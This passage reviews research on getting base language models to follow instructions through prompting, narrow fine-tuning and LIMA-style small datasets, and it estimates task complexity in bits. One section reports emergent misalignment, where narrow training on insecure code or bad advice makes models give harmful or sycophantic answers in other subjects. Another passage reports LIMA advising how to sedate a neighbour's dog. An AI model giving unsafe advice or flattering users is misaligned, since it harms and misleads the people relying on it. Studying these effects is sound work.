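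Earlier research on classification found that examples with random labels work almost as well as correctly labeled ones, and Kung and Peng saw something similar when they put wrong answers into training data. Zhao and colleagues argue that open-ended instructions are different. A wrong label is still one of the permitted labels, so it shows the form of the task, but a wrong answer to an open question usually has the wrong form as well as the wrong content.

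### More examples, and examples with follow-ups

Recent base models have context windows that fit far more than three examples. Zhao and colleagues used up to about 50 with Mistral-7B-v0.2, whose window holds 32,000 tokens, and up to 250 with Llama-3.1-8B, whose window holds 128,000. They drew the examples at random from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 requests and answers that GPT-4-Turbo wrote around pairs of skills, such as developing training programmes and using digital tools.

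First-turn scores rose for the first 10 to 30 examples and then levelled off. Beyond 100, Llama-3.1-8B got slightly worse. Results on AlpacaEval 2 were similar, with Llama-3.1-8B winning 11.6% of comparisons with three examples, 15.1% with ten and 15.5% with fifty. By contrast, dozens or hundreds of examples do help with summarisation, translation and classification. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a model can pick up a style of response from the prompt, but that the examples' signal is too weak for it to learn much more. Example translations help a model with the next translation, but an answer about digital skills courses for pensioners gives it little help with debugging a program.

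Choosing the examples well helped more than adding more of them. Adding one example, the best of 100 candidates, raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.61, and two more raised it to 7.81. The tuned model scored 8.27. The search selected examples by their MT-Bench scores, which inflates these gains, and the gains on AlpacaEval 2 were less consistent.

Adding more examples made second turns worse, until the prompted models did worse than the same models without a prompt. All the examples were single exchanges, each on a new subject. When a user asks a follow-up question, URIAL adds the earlier exchange to the prompt as though it were another example. A model that continues the pattern may therefore treat the follow-up as a new request. If the tenant first asks for two sentences about her landlord's letter and then writes "make it friendlier", the model needs to look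 back at the sentences it wrote. URIAL's examples don't include this kind of follow-up, as Anthropic's invented conversations had.

Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o add a second question and answer to examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, extending URIAL's three examples this way raised the second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. The best arrangement kept the original three and added three two-turn examples from SkillMix, with a line separating the two groups. It scored 6.71, closing somewhat more than half the gap to the tuned model's 7.73. On Mistral-7B-v0.2, the same arrangement raised the score from 5.55 to 6.31, closing a little under half the gap. Adding six two-turn examples instead of three did not improve the score further.

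So the second-turn scores in the main table overstate the limits of prompting. A prompt written with conversation in mind recovers a good part of the loss and slightly improves first turns. The rest of the gap remained in every arrangement the researchers tried.

### The same examples as a prompt and as training data

The official tuned models were trained on far more data than any prompt contained, and often had preference training too. To make the comparison fairer, Zhao and colleagues put a random set of SkillMix examples in the prompt and, separately, fine-tuned the base model on the same number of examples.

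On Mistral-7B-v0.2, prompting and fine-tuning performed equally well on first turns with up to 50 examples, about as many as the model's context window holds. Only fine-tuning could use more, and it kept improving. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting did better with 3 to 30 examples. Fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best prompt, which had 20 or 30.

This is probably the most favourable result for prompting in the retest. It also fits what Askell and colleagues suspected in 2021, when their fourteen conversations worked better as a prompt than as training data. A developer with only thirty good examples has little reason to fine-tune for single questions. The quality of the examples matters under either method. Prompting and fine-tuning both did clearly worse when the researchers took the examples from Evol-Instruct, an older collection.

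Fine-tuning's advantage was on second turns, where it did better than prompting on both models and improved with more data, even though every training example was a single exchange. With enough examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 came close to the official tuned model. The same examples made the model worse at follow-ups when used as a prompt and better when used as training data. In a prompt, the examples are part of the text that the model is continuing, so their arrangement is also a pattern it can copy. After fine-tuning, that text contains only the user's conversation.

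Zhao and colleagues also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each method moved the model's predictions from the base model's over 25 SkillMix answers. With URIAL, the predictions differed for the first few tokens and then hardly at all. Fine-tuning on only three examples changed the predictions throughout the answer, and fine-tuning on 4,000 changed them more. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding that the opening words matter most, because a prompt can evidently guide a base model through the opening, and the text already written then guides the rest. But base ranks can miss the kind of changes that fine-tuning makes later in the answer. Two models may rank the same token first but give it different probabilities, so they will behave differently when sampled.

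URIAL does not help a model that is already tuned, much as Askell and colleagues had expected of such prompts. Adding it to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 lowered the score from 7.92 to 7.58 on first turns and from 7.18 to 6.48 on second turns. When the researchers kept only the questions from the prompt, the first-turn score dropped to 4.29, because the model sometimes tried to answer all of them.

### Chatbot answers in the pre-training text

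The pre-training data of recent base models may include many chatbot answers, which could partly explain URIAL's success. The example answers in the prompt imitate ChatGPT, so they may only need to bring out a style the model has already learned.

It is hard to tell how much this matters for URIAL. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* treats the problem as serious enough to prefer an old model, OpenAI's davinci-002, as a relatively clean specimen. It compares the model to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which scientists value for its lack of contamination. But it doesn't measure how much chatbot text newer models were trained on.

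The retest gives the suspicion only mixed support. Unprompted base models did surprisingly well on first turns, which would make sense if their training text contained many assistants' answers. But in that case newer base models should also respond better to URIAL than older ones, and the first-turn score rose by only 0.1 from Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B. Anthropic's prompt also changed the behaviour of models trained before chatbot text was common, so contamination can't explain the whole effect. Running the same prompt on base models that differ only in whether their training text contains chatbot answers would show how much contamination adds.

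### What fine-tuning takes away

Lin and colleagues also looked for what tuning removes, which the retest does not measure. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, Mistral-7B with URIAL correctly answered that it was now Meta, while the tuned version answered that the name had not changed. The tuned Llama-2-70B refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, citing the distress such stories may cause, while the base model with URIAL suggested ten. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples show that such losses happen but not how often.

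*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study and measures a different loss. It uses records of psychological experiments in which 208,021 participants made nearly 26 million responses. In one experiment, people decide whether "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" are English words. The researchers gave each model the instructions and the course of the experiment up to each response, then measured how much probability it assigned to the participant's actual response. They call a good fit "behavioral alignment", which here means similarity to people, not helpfulness or harmlessness.

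In nearly every direct comparison, the base model predicted people better than its tuned versions did. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations (Cohen's d) for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for models trained to reason at length. These effects are small by the usual conventions, but they have grown. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the difference for instruction-tuned models was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

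In experiments with a fixed set of choices, Binz and colleagues found that models' top guesses about what people would choose were right less often after tuning. Tuning also concentrates probability on fewer answers, but that overconfidence alone should leave the top guess right as often as before. The drop in accuracy was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. People use rules of thumb and make mistakes, and training that rewards correct answers probably removes some of these habits from the model.

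This hardly matters to the tenant, who wants the correct rent in her summary, not the errors a typical reader would make. But it does matter to a psychologist who wants to simulate participants, or to a developer who wants one model to serve both as an assistant and as a sample of the public. For them, a prompted base model has an advantage regardless of its score as an assistant, because deleting the prompt restores the original behaviour. URIAL may well make the model less like a person too while the prompt is in place, but Binz and colleagues didn't test this.

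However, Binz and colleagues found that adding a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details to the prompt before the experiment barely changed predictions of that person's responses, for base and tuned models alike. Fine-tuning on the right data did help. Centaur, a model trained on records from an earlier and smaller version of the collection, predicted people better than its starting model by an average of 0.28 in experiments excluded from its training. The losses in ordinary assistants therefore come from what developers train them to do, and training on different data can improve predictions instead.

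## General instruction following from fine-tuning on one task

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, found a good deal of evidence that fine-tuning on one task can teach a model to follow instructions in general. They trained base models on data unsuited to making an assistant, such as answers without their questions, or only poems. Most of the resulting models could follow other kinds of instructions. This counts against the contrast suggested by the results so far, in which only fine-tuning on many kinds of task teaches general instruction following.

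The researchers measured each adapted model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval against a version of the same base model that was instruction-tuned on LIMA's 1,030 examples. The base models won 2.4% (Llama-2-7B) and 4.7% (OLMo-7B) of their comparisons. These figures serve as the baseline because the researchers didn't compare the adapted models with the base models directly. In their experience, models with reasonable answers scored above about 10%. They included OLMo because its developers had not intentionally put instruction data into its pre-training text, which nobody outside Meta can confirm for Llama-2.

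### Answers without their questions

Instruction tuning minimises −log p_θ(y | x), where x is the instruction and y the response. In response tuning, Hewitt and colleagues left the instruction field of the chat template empty and minimised −log p_θ(y | nothing), so the model was trained on good responses without the instructions they answered. Llama-2 trained this way won 43.3% of comparisons with its instruction-tuned counterpart, and OLMo won 43.7%.

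Some answers restate the question in their opening line, which might have revealed the removed instructions to the model. The researchers used GPT-4 to find and rewrite 99 such answers in LIMA, but OLMo's win rate hardly changed. The words "user" and "assistant" in the template could also have signaled a dialogue to the model. When the researchers replaced them with "A" and "B", Llama-2's win rate was still 41.8%.

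Hewitt and colleagues' explanation is that the base model already links instructions to answers. To test this, they drew random pairs of examples, (x, y) and (x′, y′), and checked how often

p(y | x) > p(y′ | x),

which means that the model finds an instruction's own answer more probable than someone else's. This held in 80.4% of cases for the base Llama-2 and 77.4% after instruction tuning. For OLMo the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. A base model can rank the two answers correctly and still produce neither, because it gives some third text, such as another question, a higher probability than both. Response tuning makes answers in general more probable, and the existing ranking then favours one that fits.

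This test is fairly lenient, because a random answer is usually on a different topic. A model could pass it by matching topics, without distinguishing a request to summarise the landlord's letter from a request to reply to it.

In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) independently ran the same kind of experiment on newer base models. Their results show more clearly what is lost by training without instructions. People judged 90% of the answers from a response-tuned Gemma-2-9B acceptable, and 84% of those from the 2-billion-parameter version. The two models won 40.0% and 37.6% of comparisons, respectively, against their instruction-tuned counterparts.

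Part of the loss was in how precisely the models followed instructions. InFoBench splits each instruction into separate requirements and measures the share that a response meets. Llama-3.1-8B met 69% of requirements after response tuning and 77% after instruction tuning, while Gemma-2-9B met 74% and 79%. One instruction asked for exam questions, each followed by keywords separated by semicolons. The response-tuned model put the keywords before the questions and used commas. The tenant would probably get a summary from either model, but the instruction-tuned model would be more likely to keep to two sentences.

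In school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.7 as a base model, 51.0 after instruction tuning and 43.6 after response tuning, with worked examples in the prompt each time. Both kinds of tuning lowered its accuracy, and tuning without the instructions lowered it more. For Gemma-2-9B, the difference between the two kinds of tuning was only 1.4 points.

Models can learn to refuse in this way too. An and colleagues mixed between 100 and 500 refusals into 1,000 ordinary answers, with no harmful requests in the training data. The models then refused harmful requests nearly as often as models trained on requests paired with refusals, although they needed more examples to do so. They didn't refuse harmless requests much more often. Each refusal explained the rule behind it, which probably gave the model enough information to match it with the right kind of request.

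### Poems, recipes and chess games

Response tuning still shows a model a wide variety of good answers. In their next experiment, Hewitt and colleagues restored the instructions but removed that variety by training each model on a single kind of task. The training answers were therefore in the wrong form for almost anything else a user might ask.

| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B's win rate | OLMo-7B's win rate |
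|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Worked solutions to school mathematics problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems, given their titles | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes, given the name of the dish | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games, given the players' ratings | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Chess was the only task that did not lead to general instruction following. Models fine-tuned on chess nearly always wrote out a game, whatever the request. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because chess games begin with one of very few moves, which makes the start of every training answer highly predictable.

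The other models mostly did not perform their training task when a request was unrelated to it. When asked how the US states got their names, the recipe model began with a hyphen, as its recipes did, and then gave a somewhat coherent answer. The mathematics model used the layout of its training data for problems similar to those it was trained on. On other requests, the main sign of its training was that it tended to end with four hash signs and a number.

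These models are still much worse than instruction-tuned ones. The poetry-trained Llama-2 lost more than three quarters of its comparisons with a model instruction-tuned on only about a thousand examples, a tiny fraction of what Tülu 3 used. Training on one task can get a base model to answer many kinds of requests, but not to answer them well. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that a developer who tunes a model for one task should test it as thoroughly as a general chatbot, because users may get it to do other things.

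### Three rules instead of training

If such different training sets all produce some instruction following, the necessary change may be quite simple. Hewitt and colleagues tried to write it down by hand. Their adapter leaves the weights of Llama-2-7B alone and adjusts the probability of each possible next token w after a text x:

p(w | x) ∝ p_base(w | x) · exp(r(w, x)).

Here r(w, x) is the sum of the token's scores from three rules. A score of −5 divides the token's probability by about 150 relative to tokens that score 0.

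- The token that ends the answer gains 0.06 for every token already written. After 50 tokens its score is 3, which makes ending about 20 times as likely relative to other tokens, and after 100 tokens about 400 times.
- Fifteen tokens have fixed scores. The rule penalises words such as "I" and "should", which the base model tended to use in mistaken refusals, and stray symbols from the template. It favours line breaks, marks for lists and headings, and the exclamation mark.
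- Any token that has already appeared in the answer loses 1.5, which divides its relative probability by about 4.5.

With all three rules, the base model's win rate rose from 2.4% to 24.4%, slightly above the best single-task result for Llama-2. Without the ending rule it was 10.4%, without the penalty for repetition 14.3%, and without the fixed scores 16.3%.

None of the rules depends on what the user asked for, so the relevance of the answers must come from the base model. This strongly supports the idea that pre-training already supplies a basic ability to follow instructions. But the researchers adjusted the scores by hand to improve answers to a separate set of 56 instructions, so the change wasn't random. They also print three answers that they didn't select for quality, and they consider only one, on the rules of kickball, really good.

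Part of the gain from 2.4% comes from removing faults, such as repetition and failure to stop, that hid what the base model could do. The same is true of the gains from the decoding settings that Zhao and colleagues tested.

### When a model answers everything with "True" or "False"

An earlier experiment seems to show the opposite. In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022; not the Tk-Instruct team) trained mT5, a 13-billion-parameter model, on a single inference dataset where every answer is "True" or "False". They then gave it other tasks, each with one worked example in the prompt. After 300 training steps, 90% of its answers to trivia questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, over 99% of its attempts to translate English into German were too.

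Wang and colleagues call this format specialisation. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 17.6% to 0.15%, and translation and summarisation scores fell to zero. The model kept its ability only on two other tasks with similar labels, and it improved considerably on one of them.

They also found that the model learns the format before the task. They shuffled the dataset's labels, so the model could learn only that an answer is "True" or "False". They then compared the weight changes that training on the shuffled data would cause with those that training on the real data would cause. At the start of training, the two sets of changes had almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1. After 400 steps the similarity was about 0.2, because the model had learned the format and the remaining changes concerned which label was right.

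To reduce forgetting, Wang and colleagues first trained a soft prompt with the model's weights fixed, so that the prompt would absorb the task's format. They then trained the weights with the soft prompt in place, and removed it for other tasks. Accuracy on trivia questions stayed at 17.6%, and accuracy on the inference dataset was slightly higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. Much of the apparent forgetting therefore came from learning the task's format.

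Several differences between the experiments could explain why Hewitt and colleagues' models coped so much better:

- **Variety of the answers.** Two possible labels are far more restrictive than a collection of poems or worked solutions. Chess, with its predictable openings, is the closest of Hewitt and colleagues' tasks to "True" or "False", and it was the one that failed.
- **The base model.** Pre-training had taught mT5 to fill gaps in text. When Wang and colleagues trained it on translation from English to French, its trivia accuracy fell from 17.6% to 0.03%. The same training on PaLM, an 8-billion-parameter model that predicts the next token as Llama-2 does, lowered it only from 44.7% to 37.1%. PaLM's German translation still got much worse.
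- **The choice of when to stop.** Hewitt and colleagues chose the length of training by testing general instruction following on their 56 instructions. Wang and colleagues kept the version that did best on the trained task. Wang and colleagues also trained for up to 1,000 steps, whereas none of the single-task runs could have lasted much more than 300, and their learning rate was a hundred times higher than Llama-2's, though the two teams used different optimisers.
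- **What counted as success.** Wang and colleagues started with a model that could do some of each test task when given an example, and measured what it lost. Hewitt and colleagues gave no examples and started with base models that almost never won, so they could hardly have measured a loss.

Because of the last difference, both results could be true of the same model. Tuning on poems might help a base model answer a question given without examples but make it worse at copying a pattern from examples. Neither team tested this. Training Llama-2 on true-or-false labels would show how much the variety of the answers matters, but neither team did that either.

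Training on a few tasks may be enough to avoid the worst of the problem. When Wang and colleagues trained mT5 on the inference and French translation data together, it answered 15.8% of trivia questions correctly, whereas training on either dataset alone had reduced its accuracy almost to zero. Summarisation still suffered badly. The trivia result fits the finding from FLAN and its successors that more kinds of training task help, and suggests that even a second output format makes a large difference.

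### Bad advice spreads to other subjects

The layout of a poem or a worked solution mostly disappeared when the subject changed, but some other features of the training data persist, including harmful ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues took models already trained to behave well and fine-tuned them on examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful responses to general requests, with the strongest effect in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did insecure code that the examples presented as educational. The models probably learned something about the kind of assistant that would give a user insecure code without being asked, since the educational examples suggest that the flawed code itself was not the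 cause.

The same spread can also occur without training on code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports it in GPT-4o after training on bad advice in various fields, but not after training on good advice. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect on average than obviously wrong advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tests three models on 168 prompts from outside their training subject, with eight answers to each prompt. The model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the one trained on bad financial advice 34.5%, and the one trained on reckless sports advice 27.3%.

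Ordinary data can suppress the effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused. *Activation Oracles* (2025) used training sets that were half bad advice and half ordinary chat, and only one of six models became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18% (± 8). Mixing a narrow dataset with general instruction data may therefore prevent much of the misalignment, though some models are more susceptible than others.

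These rates, too, depend heavily on the judge's instructions. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) had about 547,000 answers judged under two sets of instructions. The judge classed 25.4% of the answers as unsafe under their own instructions, but only 4.3% as misaligned under those of Betley and colleagues.

### Predicting how far a trait spreads

Mukherjee and colleagues looked for a regular relation between how often a model shows a trait in its training subject and how often it does so in other subjects. They fine-tuned five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon families. Some runs used unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports. In one example, a new skateboarder asks which tricks to try, and the assistant recommends the biggest stairs available and no protective gear. Others used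 sycophantic answers to legal or medical questions. The researchers varied the learning rate and other settings so that the models learned each trait to different degrees, then tested them on subjects such as cooking and home repairs.

Plotted as percentages, the two rates need not form a straight line. They come close to one after a probit transformation, which replaces a rate p with Φ⁻¹(p). This is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, 98% becomes about 2 and 16% becomes −1. The relation is then

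Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in),

where p_in is the rate in the training subject, p_out is the rate in another subject, α is the height of the line at p_in = 50%, and β is its slope.

When models were trained on medical advice and tested on home repairs, the slope was between 0.56 and 0.70, depending on the judge. The example below uses a slope of 0.6 and a made-up intercept α of −0.5. If 84% of a model's medical answers are unsafe, the probit of that rate is 1. The predicted probit for home repairs is then −0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.1, so the model should give unsafe advice on about Φ(0.1) = 54% of home-repair questions. The last column shows the effect of a lower slope.

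| Unsafe rate on medicine | Probit of that rate | Predicted unsafe rate on home repairs, slope 0.6 | The same, slope 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | −1 | 14% | 18% |
| 50% | 0 | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 1 | 54% | 46% |
| 98% | 2 | 76% | 62% |

Between the last two rows, the rate on medicine rises by only 14 points, but the rate on home repairs rises by 22 with a slope of 0.6. With numbers like these, a trait can keep spreading to other subjects after it has almost stopped growing in its original subject.

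Each pair of subjects has its own line, and models from different families fall roughly along it. In the 14 pairs plotted in Mukherjee and colleagues' main comparison, the line accounted for at least 90% of the variation. Predicting a new model is harder. When they fitted the line to four models and predicted the fifth, the typical error was about 10 percentage points. For unsafe advice, 7 of 50 such predictions were less accurate than using the new model's own average. OLMo-3 was the main exception. After training on sports advice, its slope for medical questions was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. The relation is accurate enough to give a rough warning, but not to certify that a model is safe.

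Sycophancy spread to other subjects much more completely than unsafe advice did. Its rates there were about the same as in the training subject. For example, a model that learned to flatter users on legal questions did so about as often on financial ones.

Common ways of restraining fine-tuning did little to change the slope. A lower learning rate mostly moved a model down the same line, so it showed less of the trait in other subjects because it had learned less of it. Training only the model's last three layers did lower the slope for unsafe advice. Mukherjee and colleagues compared these models with ones trained only in the first three layers, matching them by their unsafe rate in the training subject. Where that rate was at least 50%, the models trained in the last layers had a lower unsafe rate in other subjects, by a median of 28 percentage points. At low rates the two groups often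 barely differed, much as in the upper rows of the example.

Training only the later layers also limits how far useful skills spread. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on questions about Wikipedia passages, its scores on other kinds of passages and in other languages again followed roughly straight lines after the probit transformation, and training later layers again gave lower slopes. A developer who trains only the last layers to keep bad advice from spreading may therefore also get less general benefit from good examples.

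## How much information a prompt supplies and how much instruction following needs

Poems, recipes and three hand-written rules each got a base model to follow some instructions, so the model may need little beyond its pre-training. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a general version of this claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that alignment adds little to pre-training beyond teaching a model "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. Pre-training data includes forum arguments, recipes and letters to the editor, and on this view the model only has to learn which style to answer in. A small set of examples should then be enough, and if the set is small enough it might fit in a prompt.

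### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples. They took 400 from Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for fiction and 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted the requests to vary as much as possible and the answers to share one style.

Crowdworkers then compared LIMA with other assistants on 300 new requests. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as that of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in 65% of cases, Google's Bard in 58%, Anthropic's Claude in 46% and GPT-4 in 43%. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57%. LIMA also did better than the same base model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 machine-written examples.

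When Zhou and colleagues increased a set of Stack Exchange examples sixteenfold for a 7-billion-parameter model, ChatGPT's grades for the answers stayed flat. Filtering the examples for quality raised the grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding thirty example conversations to the main model's training data raised the share of excellent replies in live conversations from 45.2% to 76.1% and reduced failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty conversations can hardly teach a model to converse, so it must have been mostly able to do so already.

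The evidence is weaker for harmful requests. The training set included 13 toxic or malicious requests, paired with full or partial refusals. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test requests, but to only 6 of the 10 among them with malicious intent. One user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's dog to keep the dog quiet, and LIMA suggested an antihistamine and described the tablets.

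### Scores that keep rising

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, object that a judge's preference is the wrong thing to measure. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on growing amounts of data for one task at a time, and used mostly tests with checkable answers. The score P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

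P = a · D^(1/b),

where a and b depend on the model and the task. Doubling the data therefore multiplies the score by 2^(1/b). The scores below follow from the coefficients that they fitted for Llama-3-8B:

| Test and training data | b | Effect of doubling the data | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | All examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 7.66 | +9% | 36 | 48 | 62 (7,500) |
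| IFEval, trained on requests with many constraints | 11.90 | +6% | 46 | 56 | 64 (5,000) |
| IFEval, trained on ordinary requests | 21.12 | +3% | 38 | 43 | 49 (15,000) |

The curves show that fine-tuning on more than a few examples brings further gains, though returns diminish quickly. They also support LIMA's claim about the importance of data quality, since 1,000 examples with constraints raised IFEval scores more than 15,000 without them.

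An LLM judge can evidently favor a chatbot's style over a correct answer. In one experiment, Llama-3-8B was trained separately on LIMA's 1,000 examples and on 1,000 worked mathematics problems. The LIMA-trained model got 14.7% of GSM8K problems right, and the math-trained model got 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's in 84.4% of cases and the math-trained model's in 0.24%. Win rates don't always mislead, since accuracy and preference agreed on questions that need several facts in sequence.

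Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the models' mistakes. After 100 examples, formatting errors had nearly stopped falling, while reasoning errors kept falling with more data. The formatting result fits the hypothesis. The reasoning result could mean that fine-tuning teaches the model to reason or that it makes the model more reliable at using abilities it already had, and Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both.

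In another experiment, they collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training data ended and asked questions that needed one further step, such as who the father of a chart-topping singer is. With the relevant event in the prompt, the base model answered 34% correctly, while a version fine-tuned on multi-step questions about older facts answered 71% correctly. Both models had the same information, but the fine-tuned one used it better. Some of its lead may come from having learned to restate the event before answering.

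### The length of the shortest program

"A small set of examples" is too vague to settle the argument. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace it with a length in bits. In their terms, a task T has a distribution over inputs x and a function S that scores each output. A program P has the average score E[S(x, P(x))], and the complexity of the task at a target score δ is

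C(T_δ) = min { length of P : score_T(P) ≥ δ }.

For school mathematics at 90%, the shortest program is presumably very long, since it has to contain everything needed to read English, plan a solution and calculate. But suppose that the program can consult a model's weights θ free of charge. The complexity of the task given the model is then

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ },

where P_θ is the program with access to the weights. The hypothesis becomes the claim that for many tasks C(T_δ) is large but C(T_δ | θ) is small, even at a high δ.

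This considerably weakens the objection that scores keep rising, because a higher target may need a longer program. It also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report the whole curve of score against program length rather than specifying how short a program must be, or how high a score, for adaptation to count as superficial.

Nobody can compute the shortest program that reaches the target, for the same reason that nobody can compute how far an arbitrary file will compress. But the shortest program can't be longer than any other program that reaches the target, so a search over real methods gives an upper bound on its length.

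### A prompt, a training subset and an adapter as programs

Vergara-Browne and colleagues write each method as a short Python script plus a file of stored data. They don't count standard software libraries or the work of finding the program, so someone could try a million prompts and only the length of the best one would count.

| Method | What the file stores | What the program does with it | Script, in bits |
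|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A compressed prompt | Unpacks it and places it before every input | 3,704 |
| Training subset | Compressed training examples | Unpacks them, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers | 2,832 |
| Adapter | The numbers in a small trained addition to the weights | Attaches the addition and then answers | 8,376 |

The model itself compresses the text. A method called arithmetic coding stores a token to which the model gives probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so the file for a text x₁, x₂, … takes about

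−Σ log₂ p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

bits. A token with a probability of one half costs one bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand costs about ten. A prompt that tells the model only what it already expected to read therefore costs almost nothing.

An adapter takes more storage. For a weight matrix that turns d_in numbers into d_out numbers, the usual kind of adapter stores r(d_in + d_out) numbers, where r is the adapter's rank. At 16 bits per number and a rank of 1, an adapter for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 131,072 bits, and a model has many such matrices. One variant saves space by learning how many numbers to store and how precisely to store each.

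The researchers tested prompts with as many worked examples as would fit in one GPU's memory, and they ran URIAL with a task description and two examples.

### Short programs with high scores

The experiments used three base models: SmolLM3 with 3 billion parameters, and two versions of Olmo3 with 7 billion and 32 billion. Before adaptation, they scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about the length of a short paragraph stored as plain text, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. The shortest programs were generally prompts. If this one was too, the script took up 3,704 bits and the prompt took up the other 654, or about 82 bytes.

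The same model reached 78.4% with a program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of one photograph, and longer programs did not do substantially better. Gaining the last six points therefore required a program about 275 times as long.

Across models and tasks, prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, training subsets did so at intermediate lengths, and adapters reached the highest scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe the gains from prompts as modest. That fits the general pattern, but not Olmo3-32B's result in mathematics, if a prompt produced it.

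Following instructions required longer programs. Pre-trained Olmo3-7B reached its best IFEval score, 68.5%, with a program of about 2.5 × 10⁷ bits, or three megabytes. After the developers' post-training, which included instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, program length hardly mattered beyond 10⁴ bits. Post-training had the same effect in mathematics, where the pre-trained model had needed 5 × 10⁶ bits to reach its best score.

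Post-training has in effect moved information from the program into the weights, where it isn't counted under the definition. Post-training the Olmo3 family took about 45 billion tokens, and a short system prompt for a tuned model can draw on all of that training.

### A rough size for a 4,600-word prompt

Nobody has put Anthropic's 2021 prompt through this procedure, but a back-of-envelope estimate, which comes from none of these papers, gives its order of magnitude. At about six characters per word, counting the space, 4,600 words make some 28,000 characters. English text carries roughly one bit of information per character, so the prompt supplies about 3 × 10⁴ bits. The same reckoning, with four characters to a token, gives sizes for URIAL's prompt and LIMA's training set:

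| What the developer supplies | Length | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| URIAL's prompt | 671 words | 4 × 10³ (estimate) |
| Anthropic's prompt | 4,600 words | 3 × 10⁴ (estimate) |
| LIMA's training set | 750,000 tokens | 3 × 10⁶ (estimate) |
| Shortest program found for pre-trained Olmo3-7B's best IFEval score | | 2.5 × 10⁷ |

Anthropic's prompt supplies about 1/800 of the last figure. A longer prompt would not close the gap, because even a 128,000-token context window holds only about 5 × 10⁵ bits of ordinary English.

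These numbers don't rule out a prompt that makes a base model follow instructions as well as training does, mainly because 2.5 × 10⁷ is an upper bound. It is the length of the shortest program that one team found, and the team did not search for better wordings of its URIAL prompt. The figure is also for the very top of the curve, where gaining the last few points can require a far longer program, as it did for Olmo3-32B in mathematics.

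Training examples may also be an inefficient way to convey what IFEval tests. The researchers trained on 37,000 answers that a reasoning version of Olmo3-32B wrote to requests with checkable constraints. A person could describe all 25 of IFEval's constraint types in a page or two. A base model may or may not be able to follow such a description, but the size of the training set doesn't rule it out.

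The comparison with the post-trained model is also confounded. The developers of SmolLM3 and Olmo3 included training data for both IFEval and GSM8K in post-training, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain the collapse. A model already trained on IFEval's constraints needs little further help with them. IFEval is also a narrow measure of general instruction following. A randomly initialised Olmo3-7B scored 26.6% with the best program found, presumably because meaningless text can still satisfy constraints such as avoiding commas.

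Extra room in a prompt doesn't always help, since scores in Zhao and colleagues' retest levelled off long before the context window was full. By contrast, Hewitt and colleagues' three rules had a considerable effect with only a few dozen numbers and a short script. The number of bits measures the least information a developer has to supply, but it is a poor guide to whether a model will use that information.

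### What post-training changes inside the model

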